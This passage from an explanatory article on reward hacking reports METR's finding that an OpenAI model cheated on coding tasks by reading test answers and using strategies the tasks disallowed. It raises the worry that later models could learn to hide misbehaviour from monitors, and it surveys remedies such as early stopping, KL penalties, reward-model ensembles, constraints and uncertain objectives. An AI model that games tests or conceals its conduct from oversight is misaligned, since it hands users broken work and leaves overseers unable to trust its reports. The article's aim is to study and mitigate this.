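METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Choosing between them is partly a choice of loss function. A program that passes the tests by reading the answers is a failure for a customer who needs working software. But if the question is what the model could do without cheating, an attempt that ended in cheating provides little evidence either way. Excluding those attempts seems right for that question, but it removed all the data on several of the longest tasks.

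Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's own documentation for the model also acknowledges cheating. One would expect training that rewards passing tests to produce this behaviour, much as grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. But METR didn't examine the training, and it notes that task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

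### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before the true outcome gets worse. In the hours example, the ideal point is five hours of a, and stopping an hour late barely lowers the true outcome. The peak is hard to find because the proxy keeps rising past it. Gao and colleagues could see it only because they had a gold model. A developer without one has to collect fresh human judgements during training and keep them out of the training signal. Stopping early also helps little when the errors have heavy tails. With Cauchy errors, even the ideal number of candidates gives an answer worth only 0.45.

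The bound by Aouad and colleagues suggests optimising up to a KL divergence of about log(pM), where p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt and M is the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons would support a divergence of about 8, and ten times as many would add only 2.3. Nobody knows p for a real model, so the bound is more useful for estimating how the limit should grow with the data than for setting it.

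Developers often keep the model close to one they already trust by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward, instead of stopping optimisation at a fixed point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

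The penalty can also fail when the reward model makes very large errors. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer with a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 to the average reward and only 0.15 to the KL divergence. The other 99% of answers are the same as before, so the model is hardly more useful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors have heavy tails, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model.

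They show that if the errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful. With normal errors, a one-in-a-billion answer would be only about 6 standard deviations above the mean, so the same shift in probability would add just 0.06. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but heavy tails are common elsewhere. For example, a single bug in a program that checks code could give full marks to worthless work.

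Staying close also limits the benefit, even with a perfect reward model. Under the bound by Aouad and colleagues, the gain at a divergence of 2 is at most two standard deviations.

### More measures and fixed limits

Averaging several proxies helps if their errors are independent. In the first example, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers by the average of four such proxies gives an answer worth 2.9, compared with 2.3 for a single proxy and 3.2 for a perfect measure. But if half of each proxy's error variance is common to all four, the chosen answer is worth only 2.5, and adding more proxies with the same shared error cannot raise that above about 2.6.

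Reward models trained on similar data probably share many errors. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude in their title that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An extra measure is most valuable when it covers something the others miss. In the hours example, a second count of *a* is useless, but even a rough count of *b* would help a great deal.

It also helps to keep one measure out of the objective. After the April GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement, even when its metrics look good. This policy would probably have stopped that update. But it works only if the company is willing to overrule good metrics, and testers' judgement gradually becomes another target if developers consult it after every change.

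A hard constraint protects an attribute directly. In the hours example, if b may not fall below 5, optimising a gives the best possible result, 4.47. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot keeps every unmentioned attribute fixed, and the objective values the mentioned ones correctly, every gain in the objective is a real gain. But freezing attributes prevents useful trades between them. If we start with two hours of a and seven of b, holding b at 7 gives at most 4.38.

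The harder problem is knowing what to protect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant is difficult. A rule also works as a constraint only if it is enforced. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, so some of the behaviour METR found broke an explicit rule.

Penalising every violation that a monitor detects is risky because it rewards avoiding detection as well as behaving properly. METR finds it mildly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide their misbehaviour. It therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since doing so would pressure the model to conceal its intentions.

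### Treating the objective as evidence

The remaining approach is to treat a stated objective as evidence of what its author wanted, and to expect it to be wrong somewhere. For simple noise, this means applying the expected-value formula to each score. If every score is equally noisy, the same candidate still wins, but its true value of 2.3 is no longer a surprise. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. If true values have a variance of 1, a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 suggests a value of 1, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.5 suggests a value of 2.

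To account for omitted attributes, a system can allow for the possibility that something else matters. Suppose it has ten hours to divide between a and b. It is sure that a is worth √a, and gives some probability to b being worth √b as well. It then divides the hours to maximise the expected value.

| Probability that b matters | Hours on a | Hours on b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
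| 10% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

A 50% chance recovers most of the loss. A 10% chance recovers much less and still leaves the person below their starting 3.65, so a little doubt isn't enough.

People can provide further evidence by revising the objective as results come in. At the start of the hours example, another hour of a adds value at a rate of 0.35 and another hour of b at 0.22, so it makes sense to reward a until the two rates are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates of this kind guarantee improvement if the system changes the world slowly compared with the updates and never wastes what it takes from other attributes. Without the assumption about waste, the best guarantee comes from switching the system off immediately. The system must also not interfere with the people updating it.

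The equivalent in language-model training is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the gold score, if the coefficients stayed the same in each round. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. They didn't test this, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

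*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a stated reward and corrects it using feedback. It proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected reward is at least as good in reality as a reference policy. This guarantee rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but a policy could satisfy it and still be far from the best available.

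The case for treating objectives as uncertain is mostly theoretical, and it depends on which possibilities the system considers. If nobody has thought of b, the system gives it no weight and spends all ten hours on a.
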